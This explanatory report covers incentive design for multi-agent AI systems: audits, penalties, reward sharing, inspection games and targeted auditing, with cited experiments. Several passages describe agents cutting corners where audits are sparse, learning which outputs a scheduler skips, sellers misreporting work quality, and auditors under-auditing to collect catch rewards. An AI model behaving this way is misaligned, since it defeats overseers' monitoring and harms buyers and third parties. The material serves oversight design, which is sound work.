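# Incentive mechanisms in multi-agent AI systems: audits, reward sharing and penalties

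## Agents, payoffs and the parts of an incentive mechanism

An AI agent is a program, today usually a language model with access to tools, that chooses its own actions to carry out a task. A multi-agent AI system is a group of such agents in which each agent's result depends partly on what the others do. The agents may have one owner or many, and they may trade, compete or work together. A designer can't approve every action in a large system, but can set rules about which actions to check, how to penalize violations, how to divide rewards, and which agents may deal with each other. An incentive mechanism is a rule that makes an agent's payoffs or opportunities depend on what it does. Economists call the study of such rules mechanism design, and they developed it largely with governments and sellers in mind as the designers.

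Small versions of these systems already operate. In December 2025 the AI company Anthropic had agents bargain over real belongings on behalf of 69 employees. The agents closed 186 deals worth just over $4,000 in total, and no human approved any of them, according to Anthropic's *Project Deal* (2026). On June 30, 2026 the cryptocurrency exchange OKX launched a marketplace where agents hire and pay one another (PYMNTS, *OKX Launches Marketplace for AI Agents to Do Business*, 2026). In *Virtual Agent Economies* (2025), Tomašev, Franklin and colleagues expect a large agent economy to arise without anyone planning it and to have close ties to the human economy, which would expose people to its failures.

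### A marketplace for code

In a marketplace where coding agents sell work to one another, one agent might hire another to write a script that processes card payments. The seller chooses how much effort to spend. It can pay for a stronger model, test the code and handle unusual cases, or it can skip these steps and keep the money it saves. The buyer can see that the code runs but may not find a flaw for weeks, and the people whose card numbers pass through the script had no part in the deal.

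In *Diagon*, Liu, Shang and Jin (2026) built an experimental market close to this one. Twenty-five agents, running on five language models, post tasks, bid for them, do the work and pay each other. The seller chooses which model does the job and how hard it reasons, and bears the cost. The buyer must pay at least half of the winning bid, then decides whether to pay the rest without seeing the job's true quality score. Buyers recognised excellent work and obvious failures but were poor at judging the work in between. Among jobs that scored above 0 but below 0.5 on a scale from 0 to 1, the correlation between quality and payment was only 0.16. Buyers also underpaid 14% of the adequate jobs. Sellers therefore lose little by turning in mediocre code and cannot count on full pay for good code.

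A payoff is what an agent gains or loses from an interaction, measured in whatever unit the agent is trained on, told about or selected by. For the coding agents, the unit might be dollars in an account or points in a training run. An externality is a harm or benefit to someone other than the agents who chose the action, such as the cardholders' losses.

*Soft-Label Governance for Distributional Safety in Multi-Agent Systems* (Aiersilan and Savitt, 2026) gives formulas that show the gap between the agents' gain and the total gain once outsiders are included. Let p be the probability that a job is beneficial. In the baseline setting, a beneficial job creates a surplus of 2, which the two agents split equally, while a harmful job loses them 1 in total and harms outsiders by a further 2. The pair's expected gain is then 2p − (1 − p), or 3p − 1, and the expected harm to outsiders is 2(1 − p).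 The agents expect to profit from any job with p above one third. Subtracting the outsiders' losses gives a total of 5p − 3, which is positive only when p is above 0.6. At p = 0.5, each agent expects to earn 0.25 and outsiders expect to lose 1. Because the buyer and seller both expect to gain, bargaining between them will not stop the deal.

### Social dilemmas and equilibrium

Agents can also treat each other badly when no outsider is involved. Suppose two coding agents each write a component for the other, and each must decide how carefully to work before seeing the component it will receive. The first number in each cell is Agent 1's payoff.

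| | Agent 2 careful | Agent 2 careless |
|---|---|---|
| **Agent 1 careful** | 3, 3 | 0, 5 |
| **Agent 1 careless** | 5, 0 | 1, 1 |

If Agent 2 is careful, Agent 1 gets 5 from careless work and 3 from careful work. If Agent 2 is careless, Agent 1 gets 1 from careless work and 0 from careful work. Carelessness gives Agent 1 a higher payoff whatever Agent 2 does, so it is a dominant strategy. The same holds for Agent 2, so both work carelessly and get 1 each, although they would get 3 each if both worked carefully.

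This is the Prisoner's Dilemma. The particular numbers matter less than their order, T > R > P > S. *GT-HARMBENCH* (Cobben, Huang and colleagues, 2026) uses this notation, where T is the temptation to exploit a cooperative partner (5), R is the reward for mutual cooperation (3), P is the punishment for mutual defection (1) and S is the payoff to the exploited side (0). The Prisoner's Dilemma is the best-known social dilemma, a term that *Learning Robust Social Strategies with Large Language Models* (Piche, Muqeeth and colleagues, 2025) uses for any game in which each agent has a short-term reason to act selfishly, but total welfare falls if all of them do.

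A set of strategies is an equilibrium if no agent can gain by changing only its own strategy. In the table, the only equilibrium is mutual carelessness, since an agent that switches to careful work alone sees its payoff drop from 1 to 0. An equilibrium is stable, but it can still be bad for every agent.

Strategies can also involve chance. *K-Implementation* (Monderer and Tennenholtz, 2004) describes two agents that each choose between a fast and a slow service provider, such as a server. An agent alone on the fast server gets 6 and an agent alone on the slow one gets 4, but if they share a server, each gets half its usual payoff. There are two equilibria in which the agents use different servers, and a mixed equilibrium in which they randomise. If each agent picks the fast server with probability 0.8, both servers give the other agent 3.6 on average, so neither can gain by changing its probabilities.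 Auditing often leads to mixed equilibria because constant checking wastes effort on compliant agents and no checking encourages carelessness, so both sides randomise.

### How an incentive reaches an AI agent

A fine is usually enough to influence a human contractor, because contractors dislike losing money. An AI agent may not care about money, so the designer has to work out how payoffs will affect its behaviour. They can do so in three ways: the agent can be told the payoffs and reason about them, a developer can train the agent on them, or its operator can keep the agents that earn well and replace the rest.

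Whether a stated payoff changes an agent's behavior depends on both the model and the setting. In *Moral Hazard in Multi-Agent Language Models*, Malenfant (2026) gave an agent the choice between a safe reward for itself and paying to uncover a hazard that threatened another agent. Paying becomes worthwhile when the agent's share of the team's reward exceeds 0.35 plus the cost of looking, so 45% when looking costs 0.10. OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol never looked when its share was just below that threshold and always looked when it was just above. Anthropic's Fable 5 understood the payoffs perfectly but still looked in 97.9% of the cases where doing so left it worse off. When its partner was another live model instead of a script, however, Fable 5 almost stopped looking once the cost reached 0.15.

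Other stated incentives have no visible effect. In *I'll pay you or I'll kill you*, Meincke, Mollick and colleagues (2025) promised models tips of up to a trillion dollars, or threatened them, before asking difficult exam questions, and found no meaningful overall effect on accuracy. Those were older models, and neither tips nor threats can supply knowledge that a model lacks, so the result is weaker evidence about choices like the coding agent's, where the agent can put in more effort but gives something up to do so. Stating payoffs can also backfire. When Cobben and colleagues added explicit numbers to written scenarios with conflicting interests, the share of choices that maximised total welfare fell by 10.6 percentage points on average.

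Training does not require such reasoning. In reinforcement learning, a developer lets the model act, scores the result, and adjusts the model to make high-scoring behaviour more likely. Piche and colleagues trained several open language models this way in three social dilemmas, including a repeated Prisoner's Dilemma with the name removed and the moves relabelled A and B. The models started with cooperative tendencies, but training each agent on its own payoff made them greedy in all three games, even though nobody had asked for greed.

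Selection can change a population of agents without changing any individual agent. In the market that Liu and colleagues built, a copy of the wealthiest agent, with the same underlying model and skills, replaces the poorest every six rounds. The habits that made the wealthiest agent rich become more common, whether or not any agent was trying to get rich. When the researchers removed three agents every three rounds, six times the usual rate, both the quality of work and the agents' wealth fell sharply. This result does not isolate the effect of selection, because agents in this market also reason about their prospects, and one that expects to be removed soon has less reason to protect its reputation.

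### Why the route matters

A mechanism that seems sound in theory can still fail because it relies on the wrong route. Suppose a coding agent gains 2 per job by being careless. The marketplace audits 1% of jobs, audits always detect carelessness, and the penalty is 300. The expected penalty for carelessness is 3 per job, which exceeds the gain, so an agent that knows these figures and wants to maximise its payoff will work carefully.

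Suppose the operator ranks agents by earnings after 100 jobs and copies the top earner. A careless agent has a 37% chance of getting through all 100 jobs without an audit and finishing 200 ahead of a careful one. With ten careless agents in the market, the chance that at least one escapes auditing is about 99%, so the operator will almost certainly copy a careless agent. More frequent audits with smaller penalties, set to keep the expected penalty the same, would let far fewer careless agents through. Training falls between these cases. Over enough jobs the rare penalties average out, but a short run may contain none, and training then reinforces carelessness.

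An unannounced audit cannot deter a reasoning agent in advance, but it can still shape the agent's behavior during training. Once a developer stops training a deployed agent, a fine has no effect unless it appears in the agent's instructions or memory, or the agent's operator acts on the loss. Some agents cannot respond to incentives at all. Aiersilan and Savitt charged simulated agents for the harm they caused, but the agents followed fixed scripts, so the level of harm did not change, while total welfare fell from +262 to −67.

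### The levers

An audit is a check on an action or an interaction. The audit probability is the chance that a given job is checked. The detection rate is the chance that a check catches a violation when one has occurred, and the false-positive rate is the chance that it wrongly reports a compliant agent. An audit without consequences gives a payoff-driven agent no reason to change its behavior.

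The usual consequence is a penalty, a loss that follows a reported violation. It may be a fine, a damaged reputation, removal from the market or the loss of a stake, which is a deposit an agent must post to take part. An agent can be penalized only if it has something to lose. On OKX's marketplace, each agent has one persistent identity that builds a reputation across all its work, according to The Block's *OKX AI unveils marketplace for agents to find work and get paid* (2026). If an agent could return under a new name, it would have much less to lose.

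A designer can pay for good conduct instead. *When AI Agents Compete for Jobs* (Chiu, Zhang and van der Schaar, 2025) reports that agents in a simulated job market put more time into improving their skills when they were paid in proportion to delivered quality rather than a flat fee. Such payments can be expensive. Monderer and Tennenholtz calculated the least an outsider must pay to make a chosen outcome the rational one, if the outsider can promise rewards but cannot collect fines. It equals the sum of what each agent could gain by deviating from that outcome. For mutual careful work in the Prisoner's Dilemma above, that is (5 − 3) + (5 − 3), or 4 per exchange. The outsider pays nothing for an outcome that is already an equilibrium, because they can attach the promises to other outcomes and never have to honour them.

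Reward sharing gives part of one agent's reward to other agents, so a seller whose careless code hurts the buyer bears some of the loss. At the extreme, every agent trains on the sum of everyone's rewards.

The remaining lever is control over who interacts. A platform can match agents by their records, refuse a proposed job, or use a circuit breaker, a rule that suspends an agent when its recent record crosses a set threshold. This matters because markets with hidden quality are prone to adverse selection, the tendency to admit worse agents or interactions more readily than better ones. Careless sellers have lower costs and can underbid careful ones, and a buyer who cannot judge the code may take the lower price. Changing only what agents can see may also change who trades with whom. When Liu and colleagues showed agents their counterparts' model families, trade between families fell sharply,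 without the expected improvement in quality.

Redistributive mechanisms (fines, payments and reward sharing) let a careless job go ahead and then change what each agent gains or loses from it. Interaction-changing mechanisms (matching, refusals and circuit breakers) change which agents meet or which proposed jobs go ahead, so some careless jobs never take place. Removal does some of both, since it costs the agent future income and keeps it away from buyers.

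## How often agents must be audited

Auditing every job would cost a marketplace too much, so its designer needs to know how few audits will keep agents careful. The standard way to work this out comes from *Crime and Punishment* (Becker, 1974), first published in 1968. Becker assumed that people commit an offense when they expect to gain more from it than from other uses of their time and resources, given the chance of conviction and the size of the punishment.

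Agarwal, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *AI Alignment via Incentives and Correction*, apply this reasoning to language models in training. In their analysis, training discourages misbehavior when the audit probability times the reward an audit would take away exceeds the gain from misbehaving. In the simplest case, the designer sets the audit probability directly. Agarwal, Lin and colleagues also train the auditor, so its own incentives determine how often it checks.

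### The deterrence condition

Let g be what a coding agent gains from a careless job, and suppose it keeps this gain even if an audit catches it. The marketplace audits the job with probability a. An audit has detection rate d and false-positive rate f, and any report of carelessness costs the agent a penalty F. Relative to careful work with no audits, the agent's expected payoffs are:

- careless work: g − adF
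- careful work: −afF

A payoff-maximizing agent works carefully if the second figure is at least as large as the first, that is, if

a(d − f)F ≥ g.

The lowest audit probability that deters carelessness is therefore g / ((d − f)F).

Polinsky and Shavell (2008), in *Law, Public Enforcement of*, derive the same condition for courts that sometimes acquit the guilty and convict the innocent. Both errors weaken deterrence by reducing what an agent gains from switching to careful work. Missed violations lower the expected penalty for carelessness, and false reports raise the expected penalty for careful work. If d and f were equal, careful and careless agents would be penalized equally often, and no penalty could change the agent's choice.

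Suppose an agent gains 2 by being careless, and audits catch 80% of the careless jobs they check but wrongly report 5% of the careful ones as careless. The table gives the lowest audit probability that deters carelessness under each of two penalties.

| | Penalty of 10 | Penalty of 40 |
|---|---|---|
| Audit probability needed | 0.27 | 0.07 |
| Expected wrongful penalty per careful job | 0.13 | 0.13 |
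| Size of each wrongful penalty | 10 | 40 |
| Average number of careful jobs per wrongful penalty | 75 | 300 |
| Chance of at least one wrongful penalty in 100 careful jobs | 74% | 28% |

Quadrupling the penalty F cuts the necessary audits to a quarter. It doesn't change a careful agent's expected loss from wrongful penalties, which is gf/(d − f) whatever the size of F. Wrongful penalties become rarer but four times as large. An agent with 30 in its account could survive two wrongful penalties of 10, but a single one of 40 would bankrupt it.

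More accurate audits help careful agents. At a penalty of 10, halving the false-positive rate to 2.5% lowers the required audit probability only from 0.27 to 0.26, but it cuts the expected wrongful penalty by half. Polinsky and Shavell note that mistaken penalties discourage people from taking part in useful activities. At the original 5% false-positive rate, a careful seller whose profit is less than 0.13 per job would do better to leave the market.

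Poor audits can also make deterrence impossible. With a gain of 2 and a penalty of 10, d must exceed f by at least 0.2 even if the marketplace audits every job. Some tasks allow much better checks than others. *EigenAI* (2026) describes a service that runs AI models so that the same input always gives the same output. To settle a dispute, verifiers rerun the computation and compare the results byte by byte, so honest operators should rarely fail. This check can confirm which program ran, but not whether the code it wrote is any good.

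### Rare audits and large penalties

The deterrence condition multiplies the audit probability by the penalty, so a designer can lower one and raise the other without changing deterrence. In the example above, 1,000 jobs need about 267 audits at a penalty of 10, 67 at a penalty of 40 and 7 at a penalty of 400, so auditing costs less as the penalty rises. Becker concluded that if offenders care only about their average payoff, the cheapest policy combines a near-zero chance of punishment with a correspondingly severe penalty.

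*Optimally Auditing Adversarial Agents* (Das, Yu and Zhang, 2026) considers a population of agents that can make various false claims about themselves. It proves that if the penalty for a false claim rises, the auditor can reduce the audit probability by the same factor without changing how the agents behave. The auditor then collects the same expected penalties while paying for fewer audits.

Becker's conclusion depends on offenders being neutral about risk. If they like risk, raising the probability of punishment deters them more than raising its size by the same percentage, so a tiny chance of an enormous punishment is no longer the best policy. Becker thought many criminals like risk, citing judges' experience and American crime data. An operator that copies only the top earner, as in the earlier example with 1% audits, also favors risky behavior, even if no agent likes risk.

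Rare, large penalties deter agents more if the agents are risk-averse. But Polinsky and Shavell point out that bearing that risk also makes people worse off, so the best fine may still be well below the maximum. The argument for large penalties also assumes that agents can pay them, and an agent with only a small stake cannot.

The EigenAI service proposes to deter cheating with "light audits", in which a few randomly chosen verifiers rerun a small sample of jobs. The sample must still be large enough to make cheating unprofitable. If an operator gains 2 by cheating and would lose a stake of 100 if caught, even audits that always detect cheating in the jobs they check must cover at least 2% of jobs. Light audits also cannot take an operator's stake. That requires a separate formal challenge, so light audits are a weak deterrent unless a mismatch is likely to lead to a challenge.

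### How compliance responds to more audits

If agents are identical and always choose the higher payoff, they all switch from violating to complying at the same audit probability. Das and colleagues give an example that also fits a code marketplace. Sellers receive 1 for standard work and 2 for work they label premium, and a seller loses 4 if the marketplace audits a false premium label. If the audit probability is a, a seller of standard work gets 1 by being honest and 2 − 4a on average by lying. All of these sellers therefore lie when a is below one quarter and are honest when it is above. At exactly one quarter they are indifferent, so any mixture of honesty and lying is an equilibrium.

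The auditor's payoff jumps at the same threshold, from 0.25 per agent to nearly 1.88. A designer should audit slightly more often than the threshold requires, because aiming for it exactly risks the worse outcome and saves a negligible number of audits.

Real populations are less uniform, since agents may run on different models, gain different amounts from carelessness or make mistakes when comparing payoffs. The next table uses the same penalty of 10 and the same error rates as before. In the first column of results, every agent gains 2 from carelessness. In the second, the agents' gains are spread evenly between 0 and 4. In the third, every agent gains 2 but chooses noisily, working carefully with probability 1/(1 + e^(−(7.5a − 2)/0.5)). Here 7.5a − 2 is the advantage of careful work, and 0.5 sets the amount of noise.

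| Audit probability | Careful, identical agents | Careful, varied gains | Careful, noisy choices |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.10 | 0% | 19% | 8% |
| 0.20 | 0% | 38% | 27% |
| 0.27 | 100% | 51% | 51% |
| 0.40 | 100% | 75% | 88% |
| 0.50 | 100% | 94% | 97% |

GPT-5.6 Sol's abrupt switch in Malenfant's experiment looks like the first of these patterns, although the incentive was a share of a reward rather than a penalty. Fable 5 was willing to help even when doing so left it worse off, which fits none of them. A designer who doesn't know how agents respond would need to try several audit rates, since a single trial can't distinguish a gradual response from a threshold.

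How much auditing is worthwhile depends on how agents respond to a higher audit rate. With identical agents, raising the rate from 0.10 to 0.20 deters none of them, and raising it beyond 0.27 has no further effect. With varied agents, each increase deters a few more, so the designer has to compare the harm this prevents with the cost of the extra audits. Polinsky and Shavell show that the best policy usually leaves some harmful acts undeterred. If the expected penalty equals the harm, the last offenders it deters would have gained almost as much as everyone else lost, so deterring them has little social value and it makes sense to save the audits.

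### Random and targeted audits

The simplest policy is to audit every job with the same probability. This requires no information about the agents and gives an unbiased estimate of how common violations are. If the budget is small, though, it may not deter anyone.

Lando and Shavell (2002), in *The Advantage of Focusing Law Enforcement Effort*, show that concentrating audits on part of a population can deter more cheating than spreading them evenly. In their example, taxpayers can each gain $100 from a false claim and face a $1,000 penalty if caught. If the tax office has enough staff to audit 6% of them, the expected penalty is $60 and everyone cheats. If it announces that it will audit 12% of people whose surnames begin with A to M and nobody else, their expected penalty rises to $120. Half the population becomes honest with no increase in staff, even though the two groups are equally inclined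 to cheat.

The general result is that there is a critical level of enforcement, which does the most good per audit. An authority that doesn't have enough audits to maintain this level everywhere should apply it to as large a group as it can and audit no one else. If most people have little to gain from cheating, the critical level can be zero, and spreading audits evenly may be better. Concentrating audits also fails if people don't know which group is audited, or if they can move to the other group. A software agent that can open a second account could easily move.

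An auditor can choose its targets better if it knows where violations are likely or where they would do the most damage. *BRA-Audit* (Wang, Lin and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that does this for teams of language-model agents that pass work to one another. Before each round, a scheduler gives every output a weight. To calculate it, the scheduler adds one to the number of later outputs that depend on this output, then multiplies by the number of rounds since the agent producing it was last audited. For example, if the agent was last audited three rounds ago and four later outputs depend on its output, the weight is 3 × 5 = 15. The scheduler then picks audit points one at a time, each time choosing the point that keeps the most unchecked weight from reaching later work. If an audit finds a problem, the system discards the affected work and runs it again.

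To test the system, the researchers instructed 20% of the agents to insert errors. Without audits, accuracy on 150 difficult reasoning questions fell from 92% to 39%, and the score on an open-ended research task fell from 0.897 to 0.377. The system recovered much of the loss at every audit budget.

| Share of candidate outputs audited | Reasoning accuracy | Research score | Thousands of tokens used, reasoning |
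|---|---|---|---|
| 20%, targeted | 76.0% | 0.757 | 6.9 |
| 40%, random | 82.0% | 0.821 | 8.0 |
| 40%, targeted | 86.0% | 0.902 | 8.2 |
| 60%, targeted | 87.3% | 0.906 | 9.6 |
| 100% | 89.3% | 0.897 | 11.3 |

With 40% of outputs audited, targeting added 4 percentage points on the reasoning questions and 0.081 on the research task, for almost the same number of tokens. Full auditing improved reasoning by another 3.3 points but did not improve research. When no agent was inserting errors, the false-positive rate rose from zero at a 20% audit rate to 4.67% on reasoning and 6% on research at 40%, and to 12% and 16% under full auditing.

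These audits repaired damage but did not deter faults, because the faulty agents were following instructions and had no payoff to lose. The experiment therefore shows only that targeting finds more of the errors that matter. An agent that responds to incentives might learn which outputs the scheduler tends to skip and produce those less carefully. The scheduler partly protects against this by increasing an agent's weight the longer it goes without an audit.

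Other designs start audits in response to warning signs. *SolarChain-Eval* (Ou, Xu and Zhang, 2026) uses a language model to audit the software that governs a simulated solar-energy market. Serious warnings, such as signs of physically impossible power generation, always lead to an audit. Milder ones, such as an abrupt change of policy, lead to one only if the day's audit budget has not run out and enough time has passed since the last audit.

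A supervisor can also focus on particular agents. Alqithami (2025), in *Adaptive Accountability in Networked MAS*, simulated a supervisor that traces violations to the agents most responsible and then adjusts their rewards or behavior. Compared with training alone, it reduced the share of compromised interactions in 96% of 324 settings, but the median reduction was only 11.9%. The baseline had no supervisor, so the result doesn't show how much the targeting contributed.

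In *Repeated-Game Security for Restaking-Based Verifiable Inference* (2026), operators post a stake to run AI models for customers and are audited more often as evidence of cheating builds up. An operator's expected profit from each act of cheating is the gain minus the stake multiplied by the chance of losing it, and that chance is higher for operators that cheat often. But the security guarantee covers only operators that cheat above a minimum rate. An operator that cheats very rarely faces little more than the baseline audit rate, so the baseline has to be high enough to deter it.

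### Audit budgets that agents can see

Targeting becomes harder when agents know the policy and can choose where to misbehave. In *Audit Games*, Blocki, Christin and colleagues (2013) model this as a contest between an auditor who can check only one of several targets and an adversary who attacks one of them. Their example is a hospital looking for employees who snoop in patient records. The auditor commits to a probability of checking each target, and the adversary sees these probabilities before acting, which makes this a Stackelberg game. Blocki and colleagues argue that an audit policy, like an encryption algorithm, should work even when everyone knows it. Randomizing makes that possible because the adversary knows the odds but not which target the auditor will check.

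Suppose a coding agent has three jobs and can cut corners on one of them. It would gain 9 by doing so on a payment script, 6 on a website and 1 on a formatting task. The marketplace can audit one job, its audits are always accurate, and the penalty is 10. If each job is equally likely to be audited, the agent cuts corners on the payment script and expects a net gain of 5.7. If the marketplace always audits the payment script, the agent cuts corners on the website instead and gains 6. The marketplace does best by auditing the payment script 65% of the time and the website 35% of the time. The agent then expects a net gain of 2.5 from cutting corners on either of those jobs. It would gain only 1 on the formatting task, so that task needs no audits.

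Blocki and colleagues prove that the best policy generally makes every audited target exactly as attractive to the adversary as the one it attacks, and doesn't audit targets that offer the adversary too little. With one audit per round, the agent in the example still profits by 2.5, so it isn't deterred. Removing the profit from all three jobs would take audit probabilities of 0.9, 0.6 and 0.1, or an average of 1.6 audits per round. If the penalty were raised to 16, one audit per round would be enough. In their model the auditor also chooses the penalty, but harsher penalties reduce the auditor's payoff because they can make a workplace fearful and less productive.

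When many agents share a fixed audit budget, each violator makes violations safer for the others. Suppose the market with standard and premium labels has 100 sellers, half of whom do premium work. The marketplace can afford 20 audits and spends them all on premium labels. If everyone is honest, each of the 50 premium labels has a 40% chance of an audit, and a seller of standard work would expect 0.4 from lying, against 1 from honesty. If everyone claims to be premium, the chance falls to 20% and the expected payoff from lying rises to 1.2. The same budget can therefore sustain either complete honesty or lying by every seller of standard work.

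Das and colleagues calculate the audit budget above which this problem disappears, which is 25 audits for 100 sellers in the example. At or below that number, universal lying is an equilibrium under every audit policy the marketplace could adopt, and if it happens, the marketplace does best to use all its audits on premium labels. With a larger budget, the marketplace can commit to concentrating its audits on premium labels whenever too many appear, and lying then no longer benefits a seller even when all the others lie.

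## Auditors that respond to incentives

A marketplace that has settled on an audit probability still needs someone to carry out the audits. If it hires another agent and pays it only for finding careless work, that agent spends effort and earns nothing when it checks a job that turns out to be fine. In this situation, which economists call an inspection game, the auditor checks only if it expects to find careless work, and sellers do careless work only if they expect few checks.

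### The inspection game

Agarwal and colleagues analyze a version with a solver, which produces work, and an auditor, which can challenge it. A challenge triggers a slower, more reliable procedure that decides whether the work was good. In the code marketplace, the solver is a seller that gains 2 by being careless. If an audit finds carelessness, the seller receives 10 less than it would for work that passes. The auditor earns 4 for each careless job it catches and pays 1 for each audit. If the job was careful, the auditor loses another 1 for the false alarm.

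The table gives the payoffs relative to careful work with no audit, with the seller's first.

| | Auditor audits | Auditor does not audit |
|---|---|---|
| **Seller careful** | 0, −2 | 0, 0 |
| **Seller careless** | −8, 3 | 2, 0 |

If the auditor never audits, the seller does best by being careless. Auditing then becomes profitable, so the auditor starts. The seller responds by working carefully, and the auditor, which now loses 2 on every audit, stops again. No cell is an equilibrium, and in the only equilibrium both sides randomize.

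An auditor will randomize only if auditing and not auditing pay equally well. Let c be the share of careful jobs, R the catch reward, K the cost of an audit and E the cost of a false alarm. An audit earns (1 − c)R − cE − K on average, and skipping it earns 0. Setting these equal gives

c = (R − K) / (R + E) = (4 − 1) / (4 + 1) = 0.6.

The seller must be indifferent as well, so the audit probability a has to sit exactly at the deterrence threshold. For audits that make no mistakes, with a gain of g from carelessness and a reward gap of F, this is

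a = g / F = 2 / 10 = 0.2.

The auditor audits at this rate because any other rate would push sellers to one extreme, and the auditor would then want to change its own behavior. It isn't trying to deter sellers.

If the marketplace doubles the reward gap to 20, the audit rate falls to 2/20, or 0.1, and the share of careful jobs stays at 0.6.

| Per 1,000 jobs | Reward gap of 10 | Reward gap of 20 |
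|---|---|---|
| Audits | 200 | 100 |
| Careful jobs | 600 | 600 |
| Careless jobs caught | 80 | 40 |
| Careless jobs missed | 320 | 360 |

The larger penalty would deter sellers if audits continued at the old rate. But as sellers become more careful, auditing is no longer worthwhile, and the auditor cuts back until carelessness is worthwhile again. The auditor's payoff doesn't depend on the size of the penalty, so the auditor is still indifferent between auditing and not auditing only when 60% of jobs are careful. A designer who counted only the careless jobs caught would see the number halve because there are fewer audits, and might wrongly conclude that the penalty had worked.

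Rauhut (2015), in *Stronger inspection incentives, less crime?*, calls this a strategic incentive effect, in which each side's incentives change only the other side's behavior. People only partly follow this prediction. In the laboratory experiments that Agarwal and colleagues summarize, higher punishments reduced inspections, but offenders also responded to the punishments more than the equilibrium predicts.

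In this model, the designer can make sellers more careful only by changing the auditor's payoffs. A catch reward of 9 would raise the share of careful jobs to 80%, and halving the cost of an audit would raise it to 70%. Full compliance is an equilibrium only if auditing a careful job costs the auditor nothing. The auditor may then check every job, which defeats the purpose of sampling.

### Why learning agents may not settle there

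The equilibrium is fragile because neither side has a positive reason to stay at it. At an audit rate of exactly 0.2, a seller earns the same whether it is careful on 60% of its jobs, on all of them or on none.

Suppose a seller and an auditor are learning by trial and error, starting with 70% careful jobs and a 25% audit rate. The seller becomes more careful because audits are frequent, and the auditor audits less because it finds little. Once the audit rate drops below 20%, the seller starts to become less careful. The auditor keeps reducing audits until fewer than 60% of jobs are careful, then starts auditing more, and the cycle repeats. Agarwal and colleagues cite mathematical results showing that common learning methods can circle a mixed equilibrium like this without converging on it. They add that a model may be unable to produce the required behavior, however it is trained.

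They therefore aim for the outcome a designer would like best, careful work with almost no audits, rather than the equilibrium. No fixed set of rewards can sustain this outcome, because sellers would start to exploit the lack of audits. But training changes a model gradually, so a controller that keeps adjusting the rewards as the two agents adapt may be able to hold them near it.

### Adaptive rewards in a coding experiment

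Agarwal and colleagues tested this idea with two copies of Qwen2.5-Coder-7B, a small open model. One copy, the solver, reads a programming problem and either writes code or abstains. The other, the auditor, reads the problem and the code, then either abstains or writes one test that it expects the code to fail. The researchers run a separate set of tests to check whether the code is correct.

Each outcome has a value to the designer: 1 for correct code that the auditor leaves alone, 0.5 for wrong code that it catches, 0.1 for an abstention by the solver, −0.3 for a false alarm and −1 for wrong code that the auditor misses. The agents train on a different set of rewards, which the controller picks from eight prepared profiles. For example, one profile makes abstaining more attractive to the solver, and another rewards the auditor more for catching wrong code.

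Training ran for 80 rounds. In each round, the solver trained for 75 steps and then the auditor trained for 75, both under the profile the controller had chosen. The controller then measured the designer's average value on problems outside the training set and updated its estimate for that profile, giving recent rounds more weight. It picked the next profile by Thompson sampling, which favors profiles that have done well but keeps trying the others. It drew a random score around each profile's estimate, with a wider spread for profiles it had tried less recently, and chose the profile with the highest score.

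The main measure was the hallucination rate, the share of all samples in which the solver submitted wrong code.

| Training method | Hallucination rate |
|---|---|
| Before training | 0.619 |
| Solver and auditor, adaptive rewards | 0.286 |
| Solver and auditor, one fixed default profile | 0.598 |
| Solver and auditor, fixed rewards of 0 or 1 | 0.608 |
| Solver alone, same number of training steps | 0.622 |

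The adaptive method cut the rate by 52% compared with the best baseline. Under the default profile, the auditor was abstaining 99.7% of the time by round 46. Agarwal and colleagues explain this as an inspection game, in which auditing lost its value as the solver improved. That can't be the whole explanation, because about 60% of the solver's samples on the held-out problems were still wrong at the end. Abstaining was also the safe choice under the default profile, because an auditor lost 1 for a false alarm and 2 for an invalid test, but nothing for abstaining on wrong code.

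Much of the improvement came from the solver learning when not to answer. When the researchers forced the final solver to attempt every problem in the held-out set, it failed 58% of them overall and 86% of those it would have skipped, so it had mostly been skipping problems it would have failed. The 58% failure rate is not far below the 61.9% hallucination rate before training. The two measures aren't strictly comparable, but they suggest that the solver's code had improved much less than its judgment about when to submit it.

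The solver also abstained often on LiveCodeBench, a separate set of programming-contest problems. Its hallucination rate was 0.5675, against 0.8400 for the version trained on fixed rewards of 0 or 1, and it had the highest success rate on the problems it attempted. But it solved fewer problems overall than the fixed-reward version, and it scored worse than the untrained model on the designer's own scale. It had learned a balance between answering and abstaining that suited the training problems but was too cautious for the new ones.

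Agarwal and colleagues trained each version only once, so chance differences between training runs could account for some of the gap. It is also unclear how much the controller's choices mattered, because it used each of the eight profiles between 8 and 11 times and its final estimates for them were almost identical. The study did not include a baseline that switched between profiles at random, which would have shown whether varied rewards are enough without a controller.

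### When paying auditors more backfires

In the basic inspection game, a higher catch reward makes sellers more careful. This assumes that neither side sees the other's choice before making its own. If the auditor can announce an audit rate and stick to it, a higher catch reward can make sellers less careful.

Suppose the auditor also loses 2 for every careless job it misses, and the reward gap is 10 again. If the auditor commits to a rate just above 20%, every seller works carefully. The auditor then catches nobody and loses 2 on each audit, or 0.4 per job. At a rate just below 20%, every seller is careless. With a catch reward of 4, the auditor nets 3 on the fifth of jobs it audits and loses 2 on the rest, for an average loss of 1 per job. It therefore prefers the higher rate, which deters careless work at a smaller loss.

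| | Catch reward of 4 | Catch reward of 8 |
|---|---|---|
| Auditor's payoff per job, just above 20% | −0.4 | −0.4 |
| Auditor's payoff per job, just below 20% | −1.0 | −0.2 |
| Careful jobs if the auditor commits first | 100% | 0% |
| Careful jobs if both choose at once | 71% | 82% |

With a catch reward of 8, the auditor does better by auditing slightly too little to keep sellers careful and collecting rewards for catching the careless ones. This becomes the better strategy once the reward passes 7. Committing to an audit rate helps a marketplace that wants careful work, but an auditor rewarded for catches can commit to a rate low enough that violations continue.

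*Both eyes open* (Bova et al., 2024) finds a similar problem in a model of private auditors that inspect AI companies. Each auditor first decides whether to invest in tools that detect unsafe development 60% of the time, or to save the money and detect nothing. Investing lowers an auditor's payoff by 1 before any subsidy. The companies see this choice and then decide whether to develop their systems safely. The government wants to reward good auditors but can't tell which ones have invested.

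One option is to pay auditors a bounty for each unsafe company they catch. Another is to pay every auditor and take the money back from any that miss an unsafe company. The table shows what an auditor earns when the payment is 1.2, as in the model's main simulations.

| Companies' behavior | Bounty: invests | Bounty: doesn't invest | Refundable payment: invests | Refundable payment: doesn't invest |
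|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always unsafe | −0.28 | 0 | −0.57 | 0 |
| Safe only if the auditor invests | −1 | 0 | 0.2 | 0 |
| Always safe | −1 | 0 | 0.2 | 1.2 |

The middle row matters most. If good auditing makes companies behave safely, an auditor that invests has no unsafe companies to catch and earns −1 however large the bounty is. A refundable payment rewards the auditor for this deterrence, while an auditor that hasn't invested loses the payment, so investing is worthwhile whenever the payment exceeds 1.

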